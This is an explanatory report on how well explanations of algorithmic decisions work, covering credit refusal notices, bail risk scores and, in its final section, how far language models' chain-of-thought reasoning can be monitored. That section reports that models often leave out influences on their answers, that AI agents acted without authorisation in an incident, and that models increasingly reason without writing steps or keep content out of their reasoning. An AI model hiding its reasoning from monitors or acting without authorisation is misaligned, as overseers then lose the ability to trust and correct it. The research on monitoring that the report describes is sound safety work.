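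Five percent of consumers is still a very large number of people, and the share is probably higher among refused applicants, because errors that lower a score make refusal more likely. Suppose lenders refuse 20% of applicants without a serious error and 40% of applicants with one. If 5 of every 100 applicants have such an error, lenders will refuse 2 of them and 19 of the other 95. Nearly 10% of refused applicants would then have a serious error in their file, though lenders would have refused half of that group even without the error.

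The FTC's figures come from people who had help, which most refused applicants do not have. They also measure the value of checking a file and disputing its contents rather than the value of a refusal notice, since nobody in the study needed a notice to find an error. A notice helps only if it prompts people to check a file they would otherwise have ignored or directs them to the right entry.

### Whether the notice leads people to the error

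A notice can be faithful to the model and still omit the entry the applicant most needs to check. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to give. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among groups of related inputs, and lists the groups with the largest shares.

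In Shanklin and colleagues' example, late payments add 3 points to an applicant's risk and recent credit applications add 2.5. The points are log-odds, a scale models often use to add up risk. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points, but only when they occur together, so the method assigns 2 points to each.

| Factor | Points the method assigns | Fall in risk if this factor alone improves |
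|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and recent applications. Suppose the bank approves anyone with 6 points or fewer, the applicant has 9.5, and the bureau has recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly. Correcting that entry would lower the total to 5.5 and win approval, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Removing the late payments, the top reason on the notice, would lower the total to 6.5, which is still too high.

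Ranking factors by their individual effects, shown in the last column, would solve the problem here but fail in other cases. Suppose a model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would give neither factor any weight. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a single rule. A lender could avoid choosing a rule by sending applicants all the data its model used about them, though few people may want to check hundreds of entries.

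The explanation also depends on the reference profile an applicant is compared with. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this profile should be close to the line between approval and refusal, because the applicant wants to know why they fell short of that line. The Wells Fargo researchers allow for this, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Compared with such a strong profile, an applicant's main weakness could be something that was good enough for approval.

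Even a well-chosen reason helps only people who read and understand it. CNNMoney (2014) reported on a survey of 200 lenders by VantageScore Solutions, a credit-scoring company. More than 75% of the lenders worried that consumers didn't understand the notices, and only 10% thought their customers understood the coded reasons well. The survey measured lenders' beliefs about their customers, which may be wrong. There seems to be no published test of whether refused applicants read, understand or act on their notices.

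That gap matters because the losses at each step multiply. In the FTC study, about four in five people who filed disputes got some change to their reports. Suppose half of the refused applicants with a serious error request their file, half of those find the error and dispute it, and four in five disputes succeed. Only 20% of the affected applicants would get a correction (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). The two halves are guesses, but the example shows how a dispute process that works well could still leave most errors in place.

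### Advice about what to change

Notices are also supposed to help people qualify next time. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) reports that standard explanation methods can harm borrowers by highlighting features that they cannot change, or that would not get them approved if changed. Such features may still be worth listing because they can help borrowers find errors in their records. For example, a borrower who is told that their oldest account is too new may notice that the bureau recorded the wrong opening date.

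Counterfactual explanations look better suited to the purpose, but Barocas and colleagues object that a change in a model's inputs is not the same as an action a person can take. Suppose a bank gives one point for every 1,000 euros of income and two points for every year in the current job, and requires 50 points. An applicant with an income of 38,000 euros and four years in the job gets 46 points. The bank truthfully tells them that it would have approved them if they had earned 4,000 euros more.

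| What the applicant does next | Income points | Job points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38 | 8 | 46 |
| Moves to a new job that pays 42,000 euros | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Stays a year and gets a raise of 2,000 euros | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Stays two years without a raise | 38 | 12 | 50 |

The applicant who follows the advice by changing jobs ends up further from approval. The explanation was true, but it relied on everything else staying the same and didn't mention that changing jobs would lower the applicant's score.

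Advice that helps a person's loan application can also harm other parts of their life. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who is considering a new job for its better health insurance. A bank that recommends more years with the current employer is unknowingly recommending that they give up that insurance. The bank could tailor its advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting that information would invade their privacy.

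Other problems come from the model itself. A model that has learned a complicated pattern might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long could lose their chance. Lenders also retrain their models regularly, so an applicant may spend a year meeting a standard that no longer applies. Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal to treat the counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if its model has since changed. This would protect the applicant, but the lender might have to make a loan that its new model predicts will fail.

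The lender's interests may also affect the advice. An applicant can usually qualify for a loan in more than one way, and the interest rates can differ. A bank could describe how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning that paying off some debt would make the applicant eligible for a cheaper one. Counterfactuals also tend to highlight whatever is easiest to change, so they might mention income when the decision depended largely on something the applicant can't change, such as race. The applicant would then have less reason to suspect discrimination.

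Lenders worry that detailed advice encourages gaming, in which people change an input without changing the risk it is meant to measure. For example, an applicant told to reduce their card debt might pay it off with a loan from a relative, which does not appear in any credit file. The model would then underestimate the risk, and a default could hurt both the bank and the borrower. Vague reasons make gaming harder, but they also give applicants less help in reducing their actual risk.

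The risk of gaming is a reason to be cautious about telling people what to change. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the data a lender has about them, because removing someone else's debt from a person's file makes the model's prediction more accurate.

### Bankers and biased recommendations

Loan officers could in principle stop some wrongful refusals before the applicant hears about them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to see whether they resist discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

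The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. In the lending version, each applicant received a stake that tripled in value and then decided how much to give back. The bankers saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to. To give the bankers a reason to choose well, the researchers paid them according to how much one of their chosen applicants had returned.

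Some participants decided alone. Others saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. Each recommendation came with a LIME explanation, which graded every characteristic of the two applicants. A participant might see two plus signs next to "male" and two minus signs next to "female". The researchers told participants in advance that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

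Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against both women and Italians.

These explanations made the bias about as obvious as an explanation can. If people still act on biased advice after seeing them, lack of information can't be the only reason. Incentives may have played a part. The generic lending model predicted repayment more accurately than the fair one (91.7% against 84.5%, though the researchers did not check this on separate data). In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 volunteers put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

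Everyone who saw a recommendation also saw an explanation, so the experiment does not show that the explanations were useless. People might have followed the generic AI even more without them. Participants did not generally defer to the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. The EU Policy Lab's summary of the research, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such data could reveal a pattern that is hard to see in any one decision.

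### Predicting who will repay

A second experiment tested whether different explanations help people judge loan applications. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 members of the public to accept or reject eight applications, after eight practice rounds with feedback. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its stated accuracy of 83%. Four more groups each saw all this plus one type of explanation: similar past cases, SHAP values, an if-then rule or counterfactuals.

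None of the explanations clearly improved accuracy. Counterfactuals came closest, but the result missed the study's significance threshold of 0.01 (P = 0.015), and direct comparisons between the groups found no differences. Cau and Spano nonetheless conclude that counterfactuals helped. Further analysis suggested that counterfactuals made people more likely to follow the AI when it was right, although people found them harder to understand than SHAP values.

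The AI was wrong about three of the eight loans. Participants in the groups with AI followed its wrong advice 77% of the time on average, ranging from 72% to 85% across groups. They followed its correct advice on the other five loans slightly less often, 69% of the time on average. They made the correct decision only about 52% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the AI alone.

The choice of loans explains part of this. The AI showed high confidence in two of its three errors and low confidence in three of its five correct answers. High confidence multiplied the odds that people would follow its advice by about 3.4. The three loans it got wrong may also have misled anyone, with or without AI. The results are still consistent with Fok and Weld's argument, which implies that explanations help little with predictions nobody can yet verify.

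The participants had little experience with lending, and a real loan officer can do more than accept or reject an application. If an explanation shows that the AI relied on an unusually low income, the officer can ask for recent payslips. Neither this experiment nor the European one involved real loans, so they don't show how much explanations help loan officers at work.

### What explanations can do for regulators

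If lenders' tools describe their models accurately, regulators can look for the errors that Ana could not see. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, tested such tools with researchers from Stanford. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), they had seven technology companies analyse the same four lending models, which were built from real American credit records for 2009 to 2017 and ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. They also tested free, open-source tools.

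The researchers tested whether each tool identified features related to the model's decisions and whether different tools identified the same features. They also tested whether the results helped with refusal notices, checks for unequal effects on different groups, and checks on how a model behaves when the economy changes. Some tools found relevant information in all three areas, but no tool did best at everything. If a law requires an explanation without specifying its purpose, the explanation therefore depends a lot on which tool the lender chooses.

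A shorter paper from the same project, also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, reports that automated searches for less discriminatory models can improve measures of fairness. Such a search goes beyond explanation because it gives the lender another model to use.

Explanations could also help a regulator set limits on a model that is too complex to inspect in full. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse this mathematically. In their theory, a lender builds a complex score, *f*, and the regulator sees only a simple summary of it based on a few inputs:

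*f*(*x*) ≈ *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

The regulator can forbid scores whose summaries look unacceptable. How well this works depends on which inputs the summary includes. Most explanation tools choose the ones that best describe the score on average, but these may have little to do with the regulator's concern. In a simple additive score, each input contributes this much to the gap between two groups:

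contribution to the gap = weight × difference between the groups' averages

Suppose payment history has a weight of 10, but the groups' averages differ by only 0.1, so it adds 1 point to the gap between the groups. The number of accounts with finance companies has a weight of 3, but the averages differ by 2, so it adds 6 points. A general summary might include payment history and leave out the finance company accounts. A targeted summary would include those accounts because they add more to the gap.

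Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested the idea on credit bureau data. They trained a complex model with over 500 inputs on more than 200,000 borrowers, and calculated how much more often the lender would approve non-minority than minority applicants under different rules.

| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | 4.5 points |
| Only a very simple, fully transparent model | About 3.5 points |
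| Complex model, with limits based on a general summary | 0.9 points |
| Complex model, with limits based on a targeted summary | Close to zero |

The simple model also predicted defaults considerably worse than the complex ones, so both the lender and the regulator were better off with a complex model and a summary. The results were similar for a regulator who wanted scores to stay accurate in a recession. In the theory, requiring full transparency is best only if the lender's aims differ greatly from the regulator's or if a simple model is nearly as accurate as a complex one.

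The simple model in this comparison was a linear regression on a few inputs. A richer interpretable model, like the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia, might have done much better, but the comparison did not include one. The result is therefore compatible with Rudin's argument that interpretable models can match black boxes on data such as credit records.

A targeted summary also requires the regulator to know what to look for. One designed to reveal racial disparities might not reveal that a model treats older applicants unfairly, much as auditors who had not been warned missed the false cues in Adebayo's experiment. The summaries in this study were honest, but Slack and colleagues showed that a lender could build a model to mislead the tool that explains it. The study used real borrowers' data but a hypothetical regulator, so it shows only what a supervisor could achieve with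 good explanations.

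## Evidence from criminal justice

Courts predict people's behavior much as lenders do, but a mistake can put someone in jail for months or lead to another crime. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or reoffend, based on what happened to earlier defendants with similar records. American judges see these scores mainly at the first hearing after an arrest, when they decide whether to release the defendant until trial, and at sentencing.

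At a first hearing in Dane County described by PBS Wisconsin, the prosecutor asked for a $300 cash bond and the defence lawyer asked for a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court. The official in charge called it "a close call" and ordered the signature bond, in line with the county's risk assessment. A risk score probably has the most influence in cases like this one, where the other evidence is mixed.

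### A secret score with written warnings

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included scores from COMPAS. Three bars, each on a scale from one to ten, showed a high risk of offending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores among the reasons for refusing probation and imposed sentences totaling 11 years, six of them in confinement.

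Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process (fair legal procedure) because he could not check whether the information behind his sentence was accurate. He also objected that the scores described groups of people rather than him, and that they took his gender into account. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know which state's population COMPAS had compared him with.

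In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of Loomis's arguments. The court pointed out that the report listed 21 questions about his record with their answers, including his 12 arrests, so he could verify them. This protects against wrong data, but Loomis could not find out how much each arrest had added to his score, or challenge that weight as too high.

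Instead of ordering disclosure, the court required every background report with COMPAS scores to warn the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors
- the scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population
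- its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence.

The original judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, whose scores had only "reinforced" the other factors, and the Supreme Court accepted this. But COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, which the judge had already considered, so the scores partly repeated the same evidence. In the used-car experiment, people caught fewer errors when two assessments by the same model agreed, and overlapping evidence could reassure a judge in the same way. None of the five warnings covers this risk.

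Danielle Citron, a law professor, doubted that the court's approach would work. According to EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), she warned that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a fault.

*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the warnings by asking 878 Americans with jury experience whether to grant bail. The study used 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed people's estimates of the risk and their confidence in those estimates, but not their bail decisions, and people got no better at identifying who would reoffend. Simpler wording made essentially no difference, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the machine's predictions were.

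Only the combination of strong graphical warnings, feedback and payment for correct answers clearly made people follow the advice less. Even then, they became less likely to follow the advice when it was closer to the truth. A general warning doesn't identify which scores are wrong, so it may reduce trust without helping people catch errors. Judges might respond differently from these volunteers, but there seems to be no similar test with judges.

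### A score anyone can calculate

The Public Safety Assessment is a points table with published rules. Scientists funded by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, developed it from past data, according to the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School. It uses nine factors, including age, past convictions and missed court dates, but not race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second formula combines these results with local priorities to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

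Judges can read exactly how this tool works, so a trial of it shows how they decide with an interpretable model. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report what they describe as the first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score in real court hearings. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, clerks in Dane County calculated the assessment for each case. If the case number ended in an even digit, the judge received a printout of the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age on which they were based. Otherwise the judge received no assessment. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added information about the defendant's job or family.

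The published analyses cover 1,891 people from the first year. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including recommendations the judge never saw.

| | Judge did not see the assessment | Judge saw the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail recommended and ordered | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
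| Signature bond recommended and ordered | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Agreement in all cases | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) |
| Signature bonds ordered in all cases | 705 of 943 (75%) | 705 of 948 (74%) |

Seeing the assessment raised the judge's agreement with its recommendations by 5.6 percentage points. But the share of signature bonds hardly changed, because the judge followed both strict and lenient recommendations more often. The assessment seems to have affected who had to pay bail more than how many people did. Imai and colleagues also found tentative signs that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

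### Errors nobody can observe

Higher agreement does not show that the decisions were better. Researchers would need to know how every defendant would have behaved on a signature bond, but they can observe this only for people who received one. In the group with the assessment, 202 of the 705 people on signature bonds committed a new crime. The judge required cash bail from another 243. The judge therefore made between 202 mistakes, if all 243 would have committed a crime on a signature bond, and 445, if none would have.

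This missing outcome problem also limits what judges can learn from experience. They may hear that someone they released has committed another crime, but they never find out whether someone they kept in jail would have stayed out of trouble. Fok and Weld's argument about predictions implies that an explanation of the score cannot show what that person would have done.

Even a known outcome may not show that a prediction was wrong. If ten defendants each have a 30% risk of reoffending, about three will probably do so, but releasing all ten may still have been reasonable.

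Randomisation solves part of the problem, as D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains. Let *q* be the share of defendants who would commit a crime on a signature bond, *c* the share who get cash bail, and *m* the share who get a signature bond and then commit a crime. The judge has correctly required cash bail from *q* − *m* of the defendants, and unnecessarily from the rest of *c*. So

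wrong decisions = *m* + [*c* − (*q* − *m*)] = *c* + 2*m* − *q*

Nobody knows *q*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers compare them:

change in wrong decisions = change in *c* + 2 × (change in *m*)

In Imai's figures, the assessment raised *c* by 0.4 percentage points and lowered *m* by 1.07. The change in wrong decisions is 0.4 − 2 × 1.07, or about 1.7 fewer per hundred. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. On this simple calculation, the true effect could range from about nine fewer wrong decisions per hundred to six more.

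Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and a more refined method, and found no significant change in the judge's accuracy. They also found no clear improvement in how well the judge chose which recommendations to override. Even the best rule they found for when to show the assessment would have prevented only about one wrong decision per hundred.

Following the assessment every time would have been worse, because it recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge ordered it. Llama 3, a language model given the same information, was also too strict. The judge therefore protected some defendants by overriding the assessment, whether or not the printout helped.

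Dane County ended randomization of the PSA before these analyses were complete. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. In September 2020, the Wisconsin Law Journal (2020) reported that researchers were still compiling and analysing the results.

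The trial shows that a judge can have a fully readable tool without becoming measurably more accurate. It does not show whether readability made any difference, because the printout included the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. To isolate the explanation's effect, a trial would need another group in which the judge saw only the recommendation. The explanation might have helped the judge reject some bad advice while the recommendation encouraged the judge to accept other bad advice, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

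### Experiments with laypeople

Experiments can avoid the missing outcome problem by using old cases in which the defendant was released and researchers know what happened next. In 2018, Dressel and Farid reported that people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which is right in slightly more than 65% of cases. This suggests that COMPAS's secret formula had no great advantage over ordinary judgement.

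But the comparison probably overstates how well people predict. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that participants learned the correct answer immediately after each prediction. In experiments without such feedback, people did considerably worse. Participants also saw only a few relevant facts about each defendant, whereas a judge has to pick them out from police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments.

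Green and Chen published two experiments in 2019 on how people use risk scores. In one, people who saw a score made better predictions than people who did not, but worse predictions than the score alone. The score reduced false alarms about both Black and white defendants. However, people used it differently for the two groups, and it tended to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. A score can therefore increase racial differences through the way people respond to it.

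Their other experiment covered pretrial release and loans, and varied how people received the score. Some participants also got an explanation of the score, and others got feedback on their predictions. In every version, people failed to adjust their reliance on the score to its accuracy.

Wang and Yin got somewhat better results in 2021, when they compared four types of explanation. They wanted explanations to help people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong. For predictions of reoffending, feature attributions met more of these goals than the other types, while counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the model at the right times. When the model predicted the type of forest in an area, a subject participants knew less about, many explanations met none of the goals. This supports the idea that people need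 some knowledge of a subject to use an explanation well.

Long experiments may also make people less careful. Wang and Yin's participants made 32 predictions and Green and Chen's made 40. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, asked 47 people to guess occupations from 50 short biographies. Overreliance generally rose as participants worked through the series, but dividing the work into short sessions did not solve the problem.

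### How judges depart from scores

Field studies have found that judges rely less on scores over time, the opposite of what we would expect if they behaved like these participants. In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Stevenson (2018) found that this changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of defendants they released, and that the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

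Stevenson and Doleac found a similar decline in Virginia, where judges received scores meant to help them keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges' likelihood of departing from the advice varied with a defendant's age, job, marital status and race. Judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than the advice implied, while the other characteristics were associated with leniency. A simulation suggested that always following the advice would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. Some departures may therefore have reflected different priorities rather than mistakes about risk. For example, a judge who considers youth a reason for mercy may reduce a young offender's sentence while accepting that the risk is high.

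Bail is a better test because the judge's task is mainly to predict. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that about 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The sample was only 62 judges, but the differences between them suggest what makes an override useful. The better judges were less likely to release people when the case involved aggravating circumstances. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address is a weak predictor of whether someone will offend or miss court.

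An explanation could help a judge see what a score leaves out. For example, if a points table counts past convictions but not recent threats, a judge who knows about a threat has a good reason to depart from the score. But the table would also show that it doesn't count out-of-state addresses, and a weaker judge might treat that as an equally good reason. Judges need to know which omissions matter, and they can't learn that from the tool's rules.

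Judges sometimes do worse than an algorithm because they give too much weight to the current charge. A 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They were especially likely to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor. In simulations, the researchers' model could reduce crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. In Dane County, by contrast, the judge did better than the tool, so whether a court should want judges to override a tool less often depends on the tool.

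Judges also respond to more than the information in a score. Albright studied a period in Kentucky when judges saw the same predictions but the recommendations that came with them changed. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* reports that adding recommendations changed bail decisions. One possible reason is that a recommendation protects a judge from blame if a released defendant commits another crime. If so, explaining the prediction would not remove the recommendation's influence.

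Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence does not show judges relying on them too much. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found somewhat less imprisonment and reoffending where courts used risk assessments, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Frequent overrides suggest that automation bias is not the main problem in these courts. They do not show that judges rely on the tools appropriately, because judges who often override a tool may still do so in the wrong cases.

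### The separate case for open tools

A court can have good reasons to use an open tool even if the tool does not make judges more accurate. In *Loomis*, the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same gender. A published points table would have settled this quickly, and Loomis could then have argued about whether the rule was fair. Vredenburgh's rights-based argument is meant to protect this kind of challenge.

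An open table also lets a defence lawyer recalculate the score. If a clerk has recorded a dismissed charge as a conviction, the lawyer can show the judge the mistake and the correct score before the decision. A borrower usually has no chance to correct a scoring error before being refused a loan.

Openness does less to reveal differences in how a tool treats groups. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. The journalists could compare scores with later arrests, so they did not need the formula. Northpointe disputed their analysis, and part of the wider debate was about which measure of fairness to use. Suppose 50 of 100 people reoffend in one group and 20 of 100 in another, and in both groups roughly 60% of the people a tool labels high-risk reoffend.

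| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Of these, do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Share of all non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to receive one if they are in the first group. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot equalise both the reliability of the label and the share of non-reoffenders who receive it. Publishing the formula lets people see which factors contribute to the gap, but they still have to decide which kind of equality matters more.

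Human involvement separately affects whether people accept a decision. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about decisions on bail, sentencing and arbitration. Participants considered machine decisions less fair than those of human judges, and the researchers tested whether having a judge review the algorithm's recommendation would close this gap. Fairness ratings cannot show whether the judge corrects any of the algorithm's errors.

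At the *Loomis* hearing, the justices repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers, and the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but would have required any judge who considers a risk score to discuss its strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. A defendant could then challenge the judge's reasons on appeal, even if the formula stayed secret.

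## Whether written reasoning lets people check advanced AI

COMPAS produced only scores, so any account of its reasons had to come from the company or the court. Anyone can ask a language model for its reasons and get a fluent reply, but that reply is more output from the same system and may have little to do with how the system reached its answer.

A feature attribution can also mislead, but it comes from measuring how the model responds to altered inputs, and other people can repeat those measurements. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes everything else, by choosing likely words one after another. Suppose a bank's language model refuses a loan because of the applicant's address. If the applicant asks why, the model might answer that their debts were high for their income, because that is a common reason for refusals in its training text. No step in this process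 checks the answer against what caused the refusal.

There is more reason to think a chain of thought is faithful when the model writes it before its answer. The model chooses each word partly based on the words it has already written, so a result on one line can affect the next. But a model can write steps that its answer doesn't depend on. Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes, then seeing whether the answer changed. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the effect of these changes varied substantially from task to task.

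*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, meaning whether it seems coherent to people, from its faithfulness and usefulness. Language models are good at producing plausible explanations. Readers can judge plausibility for themselves, but faithfulness and usefulness have to be tested.

Many users never see the full chain of thought. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) reports that products may hide it, show a summary written by a smaller model, or display only labels such as "analysing". *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed vendors' features in May 2026 and found that OpenAI gave customers only summaries. Anthropic could supply the full text or a summary, but some of its strongest models showed neither by default. Users may therefore be reading a summary of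 reasoning that may not accurately reflect what the model did.

### Whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Researchers can't look up the true reasons for a language model's answer, but they can add a reason and see whether the model's text mentions it. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that an expert favours it.
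3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test on two models. Young reports that the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so readers can't treat length as a sign that the reasoning is complete.

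Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of chains of thought that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A later DeepSeek model had the highest share, and a model's training and family predicted the result better than its size. Part of the spread may come from measurement, since three ways of classifying the same texts gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, but that is too little to explain a range of 50 points.

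The result also depended on which text Young examined. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation may be that final answers are short and nobody asked the models to list every influence. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually see no mention of the hint.

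These rates determine how much reassurance a reader can take from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious. Suppose an improper influence changes 100 of every 1,000 answers, and no unaffected answer is wrongly flagged. If the influence is disclosed in the reasoning for 40% of the affected answers, 60 remain among the 960 that look clean, or about 6%. If it is disclosed for 90%, 10 remain among 910, or about 1%. Both are below the 10% risk before reading, but at the 40% rate, reading removes less than half of that risk.

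Models may acknowledge real influences more or less often than planted hints. Young describes a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An average over all hints could therefore understate how often reasoning reveals the influences that matter most for safety. Reasoning that mentions the hint may also leave out other influences.

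As Fok and Weld argued, faithfulness matters less to a user who only wants to check an answer. But someone overseeing an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, may need to know what it is trying to do. The agent's written reasoning then has to reflect, at least roughly, what drives its behaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents acted without authorisation. OpenAI said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

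### Why visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

In most such monitoring, another AI model examines an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, and raises an alarm if it finds signs of harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned that the opportunity to monitor reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

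In March 2026, OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought. This was encouraging because it suggested that they would also struggle to hide things there. But by December, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

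One of these properties is that models need to write out their work to solve hard problems. The Chinese news outlet ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. The institute has no figures on how often models do this without being told to. It still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

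Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for causes at OpenAI. One was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. Models with lower perplexity after their initial training could do more without written reasoning. This makes sense, because to predict what follows "so *x* =" a model has to work out *x* before writing it.

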